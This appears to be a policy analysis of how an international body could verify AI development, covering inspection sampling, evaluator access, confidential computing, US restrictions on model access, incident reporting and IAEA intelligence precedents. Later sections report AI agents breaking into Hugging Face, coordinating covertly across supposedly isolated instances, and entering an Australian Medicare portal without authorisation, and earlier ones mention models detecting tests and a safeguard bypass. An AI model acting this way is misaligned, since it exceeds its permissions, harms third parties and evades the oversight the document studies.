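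External devices partly avoid this problem, because both sides can examine them and fit them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. A design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would recheck random samples of these records on several different machines, so one compromised machine could not determine the result.

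Estimates of when such devices will be ready differ enormously. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure monitoring on chips and another four years to deploy it widely enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, concluding that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The disagreement is partly about what counts as verification. Scher and Thiergart found most of the technical methods unready in 2024 but thought that physical access could often replace them. A body founded soon would therefore depend heavily on site visits in its early years.

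### How many sites to visit

A body that cannot visit every site has to choose a sample. Suppose that N declared sites include d sites in breach, and that inspectors visit n sites at random. Their chance of visiting at least one site in breach is:

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that inspectors miss every site in breach. With 200 sites, four in breach and 40 visits, inspectors leave 160 sites unvisited. They miss all four only if all four are among those 160, which has a chance of (160 × 159 × 158 × 157) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197), or about 41%. So they have a 59% chance of visiting at least one site in breach. To raise this to 95%, they would have to visit 105 sites.

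Inspectors can reach a site and still miss the breach. If an inspection recognises a breach only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 59% to 34%. This is slightly more than half the original chance because inspectors sometimes reach two or more of the four sites and so get another chance to recognise a breach.

Frontier training needs a lot of compute in one place, so a serious breach might involve a single site. Forty random visits among 200 declared sites would have only a 20% chance of reaching it. A sensible body would visit the largest sites regularly and choose the others at random, so that operators could not predict which ones would be skipped. But if a state leaves a site off its list, inspectors would miss it even if they visited all 200 declared sites. They could find it only through outside information, such as a satellite image, a whistleblower's report or an intelligence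 tip.

Inspectors can sample documents in the same way, but they need to know that the developer has not chosen the sample to look good. In the method proposed by Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, the developer first registers a digital fingerprint of every record with several independent servers. A public source then produces a random number that nobody could have predicted, and this number determines which records the developer must reveal. If the developer changed a record afterwards, its fingerprint would no longer match the registered one.

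The servers must also stop a developer from registering the same data several times and showing inspectors only the most favorable sample. If ten of 1,000 records are bad and inspectors see a random 100, they miss all ten 35% of the time. If the developer can secretly make five attempts, that rises to 88%. The software already works, but it cannot show whether the developer left records out before registering the set, just as inspecting a declared site cannot reveal an undeclared one.

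### What an evaluator can learn about a model

Counting chips and checking records can show how a developer made a model, but enforcing a rule about dangerous capabilities also requires testing the model itself. How much an evaluator can learn from these tests depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only, with safeguards on | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
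| Questions only, with safeguards off | Which dangerous tasks can the model do when it does not refuse? | Abilities that the evaluator's questions fail to bring out |
| Weights, or controlled use of them | Does further training reveal more abilities? What happens inside the model during a test? | How the developer made the model, and whether it has others |
| Training records and internal test results | What data and compute went into the model? Do the developer's claims match its own results? | Anything missing from the records |

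Evaluators can already run all of these tests if a developer cooperates, but they usually get only the access in the first two rows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intermediate "grey-box" level, at which evaluators see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, but not the weights. Evaluators can use these probabilities to see that a model nearly gave a dangerous answer, which they could not tell from the text alone.

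Time limits what evaluators can learn at any level. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a few weeks even for its lowest level of assurance. The next level would take at least months and draw on staff interviews, compute records and samples of training logs. The highest levels would require years of continuous oversight.

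Evaluators also need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. A developer could submit a weaker version, or add safeguards for the test and remove them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the model in use. This works only if the body can also check the computers that run the model, which is difficult when the developer uses it only internally.

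### Why the inspector may need to be as able as the developer

The result of testing an AI model depends much more on the tester than the result of weighing uranium does. Two inspectors with accurate scales will get the same weight for a piece of uranium, however little they know about building bombs. But when a model fails to write working attack code, the reason may only be that the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

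Inspectors who are less skilled than the developer at getting results from a model can sometimes prove that it is dangerous but can rarely prove that it is safe. If they find no danger, they may have tested poorly. To rule that out, they have to be about as good with the model as its most skilled users, who will often work for the developer. If the developer spends six months learning to use a model well and inspectors have a week, their failure to find a danger is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Confirming a danger takes less skill, because once a model has produced an attack that works, a competent security engineer can verify it without knowing how to train a model.

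If developers had to prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil propose, inspectors would need less skill, because they would review tests instead of designing them. But they would still have to judge whether a developer had tried hard enough to find problems that could delay its own product.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that even full access to weights and training logs is not enough once models can detect tests and change their behaviour. The argument rests partly on a comparison of six oversight arrangements for which Rost was the only rater, so it is far from conclusive. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board also found current methods for understanding a model's inner workings too weak to prove much to an outsider.

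The inspectors would have some advantages. A biologist who doesn't know how to build a model can still judge whether its laboratory instructions would work. Inspectors who test models from several companies can also use a method that worked on one model to find problems in another. For now, these advantages may be enough to find many dangers that a developer missed. Inspection will become less reliable if models start to do work that no human specialist can assess.

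### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know things that inspectors may not learn from chips and documents, such as why the company cancelled a test or whether a second team is working at another site. Inspectors can interview them separately and compare their answers. Whistleblowers can alert inspectors to problems such as a hidden data centre without waiting for an inspection. Interviews and whistleblowing are both available today and could help check all four claims that Baker and colleagues identified.

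They are also among the few ways to verify compliance with limits on research, which can need much less computing power than a frontier training run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely an employee is to report a secret project. If each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A government running a secret project would keep the group small, choose loyal people and threaten them with prison. These people would probably also lie in interviews, and Baker and colleagues caution that better lie detection, if it existed,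 would be open to abuse.

Whistleblowers are likely to be more useful against a company that hides something from its government than against a government that hides something from the world. Even in the company's case, the oversight body would have to protect them from retaliation, which it could hardly do without the host state's help. It would also have to check their reports, since an angry employee or a rival state could invent one.

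### What a thorough check gives away

Checks that reveal more about compliance also tend to expose more valuable secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. A state will accept limits only if it can verify that its rival obeys them too, but a check thorough enough to reassure one state may also show it what to steal from the other or where to attack. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely show, they may not reach an agreement even though both would prefer one.

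A rival could learn a great deal from an inspection of AI development. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a state has and where it is. Inspectors who rerun a training job may see the code and data. Charnock and colleagues note that even the word probabilities available at the grey-box level can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Access to the weights is the most dangerous, because an inspector could copy them and have the whole model.

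Limits on the number of chips or the size of training runs are easier to check safely than rules about what a model can do, but they are a poorer guide to the danger.

#### Managed access and confidentiality

Managed access is the standard way to protect confidential information during chemical weapons inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they select at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not break the treaty. A state could use the same approach in a data centre to hide customer names or cover a new cooling system. But the inspectors would be there to check the computers, so letting the operator log them off would defeat the purpose of the inspection.

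For model tests, Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries. Evaluators could read sensitive documents in a secure room at the company, work with an escort, and use temporary accounts that record everything they do. Confidentiality agreements would include penalties for leaks. These measures should work fairly well against a careless consultant or one who wants to sell secrets to a competitor, but less well against an inspector who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service.

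The body could also show the evidence to a few staff and tell its members only the conclusion. This would reduce leaks, but the members would have to trust the staff. China would probably not accept a statement that an American laboratory had passed, especially if most of the staff who had seen the evidence came from American allies.

#### Privacy-preserving hardware

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. Confidential computing is the most developed example. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the evaluator supplies encrypted test questions. After both sides review the test program, a chip runs it in a sealed area and releases only the score, so the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

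Some recent chips can already do this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection may fail against a state's best attacks. Sealing a whole frontier training run across thousands of chips is even harder. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a mathematical claim without revealing the data behind it, would require less trust in the chip but are still far too slow for large models.

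The Board also suggests neutral data centres rival states would build and guard together. Inspectors could use them to rerun training jobs or test models, and MIRI's design would disconnect the machines from outside networks and wipe their memory afterwards. A developer would still have to bring its code or weights into a building its rival helped build. The United States might accept that for an older model well before it did for its newest one.

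All these tools also work best when both sides agree on the exact test in advance. But good evaluators often change their approach when a model does something unexpected, and each new question could reveal something the developer wants to keep secret. A sealed test can confirm that a model scores below an agreed limit, but it is much less suited to finding a danger that nobody thought to test for.

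## How companies and host states control access to models

Early in 2026, outside testers mainly needed the developer's consent to get access to an unreleased frontier model. From June, testers outside the United States increasingly needed the US government's consent as well.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

The US CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five large developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part, sometimes in classified settings. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations,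 including some of unreleased models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported these details in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which does not explain who may publish the results or whether allied governments receive them.

In June, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI would keep testing models for the government but might no longer be able to share its findings with the public. Some officials thought that President Trump's executive order of 2 June had given CAISI's work to a new group.

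That order asks companies to submit models to the government voluntarily for 30 days before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to the Chatham House commentary *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the US government sees a model before any other "trusted partner" and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would show its detailed testing framework only to companies that might take part. Allies therefore cannot tell from public documents which models the order covers or what a model has to do to pass.

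The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements for access to models before deployment. It has published findings awkward for developers. In April it reported that a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August it caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, as The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts.

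A testing institute that relies on voluntary access can publish independently but has much less control over its next test. A developer can give it a few days, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or no access at all, and the institute has no legal remedy.

### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's teams together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

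Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

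Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

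The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the selected American organisations while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the conditions in a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

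*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the original alarm was excessive. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

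Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have had information it did not share. But an outside tester with the Amazon report and access to the older models could have checked the central claim quickly. A second opinion would have been valuable, but the directive prevented foreign testers from using Fable 5 to provide one.

In late June, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most capable cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called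 participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both descriptions could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company that has just lost its main product for more than two weeks will probably treat a voluntary request as an order.

### Whether allies kept access

It is unclear whether the UK institute kept any access to the two models in June. As Anthropic described it, the directive had no exception for allied governments, and the shutdown applied to all users. Chatham House listed foreign AI safety institutes among those that such restrictions exclude. British testers may have had a private arrangement, but they would have needed American permission to use a model they had helped to test before its launch.

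The EU's experience is better documented. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended the offer within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

European commentators mostly objected to the unpredictability and to the principle of American control. Chatham House argued that the changes of course confused markets and made international cooperation harder, and that excluding allies would leave everyone with weaker evidence in a shared crisis. RUSI saw the episode as part of a broader shift towards treating access to frontier models as a security matter rather than a subject for open political debate. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models.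 This might satisfy the countries included, but it would exclude most UN members.

### The UK institute's lost autumn models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model. The institute later said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

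On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an unnamed official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model to the institute.

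The policy then changed again. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed this to weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, some held at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal in Washington. That may overstate the change, because the institute could test a model before its release and still have to wait for the Americans to finish. Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1.

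When asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain is a close American ally and has what Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government testing body. If it needed the help of ministers and a king to keep its access, a new international secretariat with Chinese and Russian members could expect much less access.

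The American policy also puts pressure on the testing network that Britain coordinates. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that a group of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on the institute beyond the next two years. His prediction predates the October agreement and may prove too pessimistic, but he seems right about the motive, because a host state has more reason to control what a multinational body sees when that body has more authority.

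### How long incidents stay inside a company

Developers also control what outsiders learn after something goes wrong. The most serious known case of 2026 began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably done it.

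OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face probably could not have learned this from its own servers. Investigators needed OpenAI's records, and OpenAI chose to give them access.

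In June an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September. Australia belongs to the International Network of testing offices, but membership gave it no right to an earlier warning. Narayan's *Build machines that serve us*, in The Tribune, cites an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government website as a reason for Britain to prepare for such incidents.

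The table compares what an international body would have known under two arrangements. In the first, the body has no right to reports, as in every existing arrangement outside the EU. In the second, which is hypothetical, developers must tell the body about an incident within three days of discovering it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | August |
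| Body with no right to reports | Knows of an attack on 16 July, but not who did it | Knows nothing before 10 September, unless someone leaks it |
| Body with a three-day rule | Knows who did it by 23 July | Knows between early August and 3 September |

A reporting rule would have alerted Australia at least a week sooner, and perhaps more than a month sooner. It would not have helped in the weeks before August, because OpenAI apparently did not know then what its agent had done. Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and its September review added a fourth case.

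A body could shorten this period by taking reports from victims as well as developers. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the body could have asked every frontier developer to search its logs for connections to Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have found its agents a few days earlier. The body would need only a list of contacts and a duty for developers to answer. This would help less when the victim has not noticed anything, as seems to have happened in Australia.

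Both companies may have acted in good faith. An early report can be wrong, and publishing details of a break-in before the victim has fixed the vulnerability can invite more attacks. These are good reasons to delay publication, but a confidential report to the affected government carries much less risk. In the Medicare case, the company that caused the breach also decided when Australia could begin to protect its citizens' data.

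### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed itself to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could observe a model during training and internal use, which pre-release testing mostly misses. They could also notice an incident before the company had decided how to describe it. If an embedded evaluator had been reading the agents' messages in July, OpenAI might have learned about the attack on Hugging Face from someone working inside the company.

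The value of the promise depends on who chooses the evaluators and whom they may tell. An evaluator who reports only to the company's management is useful to the company but gives foreign governments no information, while one who reports to CAISI helps the host state. For an international body to benefit, the company would have to let evaluators report directly to that body, and the host state would have to permit it. The host state could easily withdraw that permission, as the June directive shows. The directive applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so it would also have stopped any foreign evaluator from using the models.

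Anthropic's commitments to the US government are more specific. After the June dispute, it promised designated American agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff, computing power and prompt reports of serious attempts to get around its safeguards. It hoped this work would offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination. The template would be good if other governments received the same things, but so far Anthropic has promised them only to the United States.

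### The Commission's compulsory requests

The European Commission's new power to demand information took effect in August 2026, and the Commission began using it that month. A spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 26 August 2026). The requests followed the hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

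The Commission did not name the recipients. Mondaq (2026) relays reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to document how they test models for cybersecurity risks and what stops a model from taking unauthorised actions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview. She said the Commission did not send them to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

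The Commission could send the same questions to competitors on three continents without first asking the US or Chinese government, and could compare the answers, which is real progress for multinational oversight. It is not yet clear how fully the companies answered. Documents are also easier to obtain than access to models, since a company can describe its security practices without giving anyone a model.

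The Commission would find it harder to demand access to a model that the United States wants to keep at home. It might struggle to do so for Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market and Anthropic initially offered this one only to American organisations. A host state that keeps a model from Europeans may therefore also keep it from European regulators, even though the model could still harm Europe if someone stole or misused it.

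Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells in Europe. The Commission could therefore argue that the Act covers the model whatever its safeguards, and ask to test it with them off. Anthropic might accept this, as developers already do for CAISI. But if an American export directive were in force, Anthropic would have to disobey either the American government or the Commission. It would almost certainly obey the American government, because breaking American export controls can be a crime, while the Commission would impose a fine, and Anthropic's staff and computers are mostly outside Europe.

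According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said in the spring that companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models from August. Yet ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through months of talks with Anthropic, during which Washington once withdrew the offer. The new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the talks, but they did not get ENISA access to the current model.

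### Whether host states should control access

The United States has some good reasons to control who sees a model. Anthropic says its model Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Each additional tester gives spies another place to steal access from, and a dishonest tester could use the model to attack someone. If the model reveals a flaw in American power grids or banks, the government will want to fix it before foreigners can find it. The official gave Politico this last reason, and British or French officials would probably feel the same about a model of their own.

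Host states can also act quickly. The Commerce Department cut off foreign access with one letter, three days after the launch. A multinational council would have needed to meet, agree on the facts and ask the US government to enforce its decision. Companies may also share trade secrets more readily with a government whose courts they can use than with a large body whose staff come from competing countries.

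These arguments are much stronger for reviewing a model first than for keeping it from everyone else. Chatham House points out that tight restrictions on a valuable technology do not fully prevent its spread, and that stopping a model just before release does not slow development of the next one. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June directive withdrew Fable 5 over a capability that other companies' models still on sale also had.

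Exclusion can also keep the most capable testers from examining a model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that the UK institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, Washington prevented the more capable office from looking for dangers that would also affect Americans. Having more independent testers makes it more likely that one finds a problem the others missed, provided they do not all use the same methods.

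The host state also has a conflict of interest. The Trump administration wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and it decides what foreigners learn about the American companies' failures. It can be too secretive when a model embarrasses a favoured company, or too harsh when it is in dispute with the developer. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a security risk when the June directive arrived. The timing does not show that the directive was retaliation, and the government treated OpenAI's next model cautiously too, but outsiders have no good way to rule retaliation out because the evidence and the testing framework are both secret. In September, organisations from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

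A treaty could give the United States first access to new American models, but only for a limited time. The host state could have exclusive access for 30 days, for example, which is the period the June executive order already uses. After that, the body's testers would get access unless the host state gave them a specific written reason for refusing. The body could not force the United States to hand over a model, but it would know that the model existed and that access had been refused, which is more than the UK institute could count on in September.

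China would expect the same 30 days for its own developers. The United States would then have to choose between keeping its newest models to itself and seeing China's a month after Beijing does. So far it has chosen secrecy, though nobody has publicly offered it that exchange.

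## Intelligence supplied by powerful members

Developers and host states can give an oversight body access to the models and data centres it already knows about. To find a model or data centre that a state has hidden, the body will usually need a tip, often from another state's intelligence service. An international inspectorate can't recruit spies in its members' laboratories or intercept their calls, and few states would join one that did. It can buy satellite pictures, but these miss small or well-hidden data centres. The United States and China can find out far more, but each has strong reasons to accuse the other and to protect its own companies.

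### How the IAEA came to accept intelligence

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared, and they missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. They uncovered it only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them wider powers and governments told them where to look. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), an article by two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, describes the argument that followed. In December 1991, IAEA Director General Hans Blix told the Board of Governors that outside information had been decisive, and that an agency relying on officials in Baghdad would have become a "paper tiger". He wanted to accept information from any source, including intelligence services, and have two specialists assess it and report directly to him. He knew that suppliers might have ulterior motives, but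 thought that ignoring their information would be a bigger mistake.

Western members supported him. Members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected that the agency would come to resemble Interpol and make spying respectable. They added that the countries that had sold Iraq its nuclear equipment were equally to blame. In February 1992 the Board settled on a compromise. It reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional places, and it decided that inspectors should check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. Inspectors can check correctness by measuring the declared items, but to check completeness they have to look for undeclared ones.

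The Board did not take up Blix's request that all members hand over what they knew about violations, so members could still choose what to share and when. In a statement carried by IRNA (2014), Iran later disputed even the compromise text, calling it a chairman's summary that never became a Board decision.

The agency gave its first detailed account of the procedure in IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Third-party information is voluntary, and can come from private individuals as well as governments. It includes reports of suspicious attempts to buy equipment as well as the findings of intelligence services, and makes up a very small part of what the agency receives. States send in about 700,000 entries a year on their own nuclear material. A tip goes through roughly four steps:

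1. A government hands over the material. According to two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, whom Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, quotes, it usually gives documents to the Director General's office or the head of safeguards, or invites officials to a private briefing at its embassy.
2. Specialists judge whether the source is credible and the technical details make sense. They compare the material with the accused state's declarations, inspection results, published research and satellite images, which the agency bought from about 20 commercial suppliers in 2014.
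3. If the tip still raises a serious question, the agency takes it to the accused state first. It may ask for an explanation by letter or request a visit.
4. If credible signs of weapons work emerge, the agency informs the Board.

The agency said that most such questions were resolved. It had found some tips accurate and others not credible, but gave no figures for either.

The third step is weak partly because the agency had no established process for showing the intelligence to the accused state or the Board, as Rauf and Kelley pointed out. Rauf told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that suppliers often insist on anonymity and forbid the agency to show the accused state what they provide. A state may therefore have to answer questions about a building without seeing the document that prompted them.

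### UNSCOM and the use of inspectors as collectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles after 1991. It could go almost anywhere in Iraq but had few technical means of its own, so member governments lent it experts, surveillance flights and listening equipment. Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors, so UNSCOM began to intercept the units' radio traffic to find out how they did it.

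In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used these operations to spy on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, partly with equipment that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about. Because the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, the same intercepts could help inspectors find weapons and help the United States in its effort to overthrow him. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists and former inspectors, and it is still unclear how much the United States learned this way.

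Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and used the accusation as an excuse to obstruct them. The reports showed that the accusation was partly true. By then inspections had stopped, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. The inspectors stayed away for almost four years. When they returned, Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors.

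That rule is hard to apply completely. If inspectors visit a warehouse the day after the United States mentions it, American analysts learn from the inspection report whether their source was right. Rauf and Kelley warned that the IAEA should not become a "feedback loop" through which intelligence services test their own information. Intelligence services would be more tempted to use an AI body this way, because a visit to a rival's data centre could also reveal commercially and militarily valuable techniques.

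### The forged Niger papers

In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several governments claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which, if true, would have been strong evidence of a revived weapons programme. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and in February the United States handed over the documents. According to an internal CIA memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the United States had received them from another government and warned the IAEA that they might not be genuine.

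The agency asked Iraq and Niger for their accounts. Both denied the sale, and Iraq suggested that the story might have come from an official's visit to Niger in February 1999. Inspectors then compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of real letters from Niger's government. On 7 March the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed. In the same speech, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he also rejected another prominent claim, that Iraq had probably bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The CIA memo, written four days later, did not dispute the finding about Niger.

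One of the IAEA officials who handled the case recalls it in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American national laboratory. Obtaining the papers, about a dozen pages, took months. The problems were obvious once he had a couple of hours to read them. He was disturbed that the papers had already passed through several national intelligence systems, and he suspected that analysts had shaped their work to please superiors who expected proof against Iraq. This is one man's interpretation, and the American warning shows that at least some people in Washington had doubts.

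The case is good evidence that an inspectorate can catch a forgery if it has genuine material to compare it with. The IAEA had letters from Niger and years of experience in Iraq. A new AI body would have no archive of real training logs from Chinese or American laboratories, and someone with access to a good language model could produce convincing fakes with little effort.

The agency caught the forgery, but the war still began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's speech. Exposing the forgery also did not improve the agency's standing with members who distrusted intelligence. Another IAEA veteran in the same interviews said that the agency had largely overcome this distrust in the early 1990s, but had to start the argument again because of the Niger affair.

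### The Syrian reactor

Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert on 6 September 2007. The IAEA asked for information as soon as the attack became public, as Trend reported, but received none until 24 April 2008, 231 days after the bombing. The United States then told the agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet operating and contained no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, deplored the delay and said that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification" (ElBaradei, 2008, *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*).

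Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. If it was building one, its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare the reactor at the planning stage, and Mail & Guardian reported that the project was said to date from 2001. An early tip would have let inspectors ask to see the building while it was standing. UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (2008) reported that inspectors instead went in June 2008, nine months after Israel had destroyed the building. The White House accused Syria of burying the remains.

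Israel may have had a rational motive to keep quiet. A request from inspectors would have warned Syria, which could have refused entry for months while it finished the reactor. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material. A government may well prefer to act alone if it doubts that inspectors will move quickly or that other states will act on their findings.

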